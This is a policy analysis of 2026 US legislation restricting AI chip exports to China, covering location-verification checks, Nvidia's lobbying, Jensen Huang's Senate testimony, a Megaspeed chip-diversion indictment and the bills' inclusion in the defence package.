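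In a ping-based check, a server at a known location sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets an answer within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres round trip, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer. A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot speed up the signal, so a distant chip cannot pass for a near one unless someone copies the secret code that identifies it.

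The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, pointed out that a few software engineers had built a working demonstration on an H100 within weeks. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objected that any such feature gives hackers a new way into the chips, including those in American and allied data centres.

Nvidia has said it wants "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." *The Chip Security Act*, by CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, replied that the bill explicitly forbids such features. This overstates the clause it quotes, which says only that nobody may interpret the bill "as requiring" a kill switch or similar mechanism. The clause does not stop anyone from building one.

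Location checks also do not show who is using a chip. A Chinese developer that rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia would pass every check, because the chips are where they should be.

### The defence bill and the lobbying

Supporters attached the AI OVERWATCH Act to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets military policy. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, so a measure inside it has a much better chance of becoming law than a bill on its own. A president who dislikes the measure would have to veto the whole defence bill to block it.

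Banks got his bill into the Senate's version of the defence bill in July (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). The House passed its own version that month by only 216 votes to 212, largely along party lines (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). The two chambers then had to agree on one text, which gave opponents several months to get the chip provisions removed. Nvidia had seen the GAIN AI Act removed at the same stage a year earlier.

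Huang had publicly opposed the AI OVERWATCH Act since the winter. When conservative influencers attacked the bill in January, Mast blamed Huang and his "paid minions", although nobody has shown that Nvidia paid the influencers.

In September, Nvidia and AMD asked the White House and senior Commerce Department officials to press lawmakers to remove or soften the provisions. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) summarised a Politico report on this effort. Both companies argued that broad restrictions would speed up the development of China's chip industry and cause American companies to lose a large market. AMD shared Nvidia's interest because AMD's MI325X qualifies for sale to China under the January rule.

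Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that month helped critics of the chip sales. Huang and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, attended the state dinner for Xi. Warren had written to Trump beforehand, asking him to confirm that Huang would not take part in the negotiations. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) described Senate Democrats pressing the president over his dealings with Xi.

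Mills also cited a forecast by the research firm Bernstein that Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market would fall from about 40% in 2025 to 8% by the end of 2026. Nvidia can use the forecast to argue that it is losing the market to Huawei, whose share Bernstein expected to reach about 50%. The bill's supporters can point out that most of the fall would come in a year when Washington had loosened its rules, which suggests that defeating the bill would not win the market back.

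Anthropic declined to comment on the AI OVERWATCH Act in January, but later that year Amodei asked lawmakers to cut off chip exports to China.

Amodei repeated the request on 27 July, during the dispute over open-weight models, saying that powerful chips and chipmaking equipment should not go to China. He was mainly denying the accusation that Anthropic had lobbied to ban open-weight models, as Chen reported in *Anthropic CEO denies seeking open-weights ban, outlines national security priorities* (2026).

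Amodei's position on chips was stricter than the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would leave some H200 sales possible. The bill did not cover his request about equipment.

In a September essay, Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development. At Davos he had said that American companies could agree to slow down if China lacked the chips to overtake them. His support for a slowdown gives him another reason to want chip controls. It also gives Chinese readers another reason to suspect him, because American companies would keep their lead while slowing down. Fudan University's complaint that his proposals overlap with Anthropic's commercial interests is accurate, but it does not show that a slowdown would be unsafe or unnecessary.

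### Huang's resignation and return

Nvidia lost goodwill in Congress in November. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November in a scandal over a classified memo about his relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive of the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed. US officials suspected her of ties to Chinese intelligence, an allegation China denied. Nvidia's board said Jensen Huang posed no security risk and reinstated him on 23 November.

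Trump administration officials spent a weekend planning Jensen Huang's return as Nvidia's CEO and offered the company assurances, according to CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO*. Huang later told senators that Trump had phoned him twice while he was out of the job, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to let the board speak to officials.

The relationship matters for chip policy because Megaspeed was a large Nvidia customer. Investigators want to know whether Nvidia's chips reached China through Megaspeed, and whether Huang's relationship affected how Nvidia treated the company. House members questioned him in private for more than 11 hours on 1 December, and the Senate Banking Committee questioned him in public two days later.

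In his written testimony, Huang denied giving Alice Huang any confidential information and said he had not believed that she was a spy or that Megaspeed was diverting chips. He said that, to his knowledge, Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them. His statements about diversion describe what he and Nvidia believed, so they could be true even if diversion took place.

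He conceded that smuggling was happening, telling the committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). This reversed his earlier denials. The Foundation for American Innovation had cited one of them when it argued for location checks.

Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, said the "door must be slammed shut" on chips reaching China. Warren accused Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang of lying to the public and to investors to justify his sales there. Both statements appear in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026).

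On 8 December, the Justice Department unsealed an indictment of Shuwei "Sam" Shao, the head of a Chinese electronics company. Scripps News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reported that he was charged with conspiring to send servers with Nvidia chips to China for Megaspeed. Prosecutors valued the servers at about $2.5 billion, according to ChinaTechNews' *CEO linked to Megaspeed charged with conspiring to divert Nvidia chips* (2026), and alleged that some of Megaspeed's customers had ties to the Chinese military. The three defendants do not include Nvidia or Huang. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, and no court has found that it diverted any chips.

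If the allegation is true, the scheme was worth more than twice the $1 billion that Amodei thought smugglers could hide, but well under the $10 billion he thought they would struggle to hide. It would also exceed Nvidia's legal H200 sales to China of less than $962 million in the quarter to July. In that case, a law that governed only licences would miss much of the trade.

Prosecutors also allege that the conspirators kept non-working replicas of the servers to show American inspectors after the real ones had gone to China. A replica might satisfy an inspector who counts machines, but it could not respond to a coded message from a location server. This is an argument for the ping-based version of the Chip Security Act over the one that accepts inspections alone.

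The case shows little about the danger of licensed H200 sales, because smugglers bypass the licensing system. But the January rule relies heavily on Nvidia and its customers to certify who will end up using the chips. Senators who doubt that Nvidia knew its own customers have reason to doubt those certifications too.

### Where the bills stood in December

On 3 December, Tim Scott approved adding the chip bills to the defence package. It was the first time he had signalled support for them, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the bills and needed only his consent.

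By 9 December, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act were both in the House's final version of the defence bill, and Congress was on course to pass it within days. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) attributed this to new criticism of Huang from both parties. The scandal probably made the bills harder to oppose, but it cannot explain most of their support, because Mast's committee had voted 42 to 2 in January and Scott had given his approval shortly before the hearing began.

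The negotiators had changed the AI OVERWATCH Act so that it would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres, which the earlier version did not cover. Neither Faisal nor The Business Times mentions the plan to cancel existing licences, so it may have been dropped.

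If the bill became law in December 2026, its 18-month ban would end in June 2028, while Trump was still in office. Until then, he could not trade Blackwell chips for a concession from Xi. The ban would otherwise change little, since his administration already keeps those chips from China.

The final Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. Nvidia had already announced on 30 November that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence.

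The package included a third bill, the MATCH Act, on chipmaking machines. It would restrict sales by ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan, and give allied governments 150 days to adopt matching rules. ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China. Amodei had asked for limits on this equipment in July, and Anthropic had asked the Senate for them a year earlier.

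Huang seems to have softened his opposition by then. At the hearing, Banks reminded him that Nvidia had fought the GAIN AI Act and asked, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Banks said Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against the bill, but it probably spent less, since $5 million is roughly what it spent on all its federal lobbying in 2025.

Nvidia also had less to lose from limits on direct sales than it had in January. Faisal reported that it had stopped selling licensed H200s to China and had earned $2.4 billion there in its latest quarter from less advanced chips, about 2% of its revenue. The limits on remote use could cost it more, because Chinese companies that rent chips in data centres abroad create demand for Blackwell systems, which Nvidia can legally sell to the data centres' owners.

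Chinese buyers could still purchase the H200, whose sale to China Amodei called "crazy", but each sale would need a licence from the administration, and Congress could block that licence.
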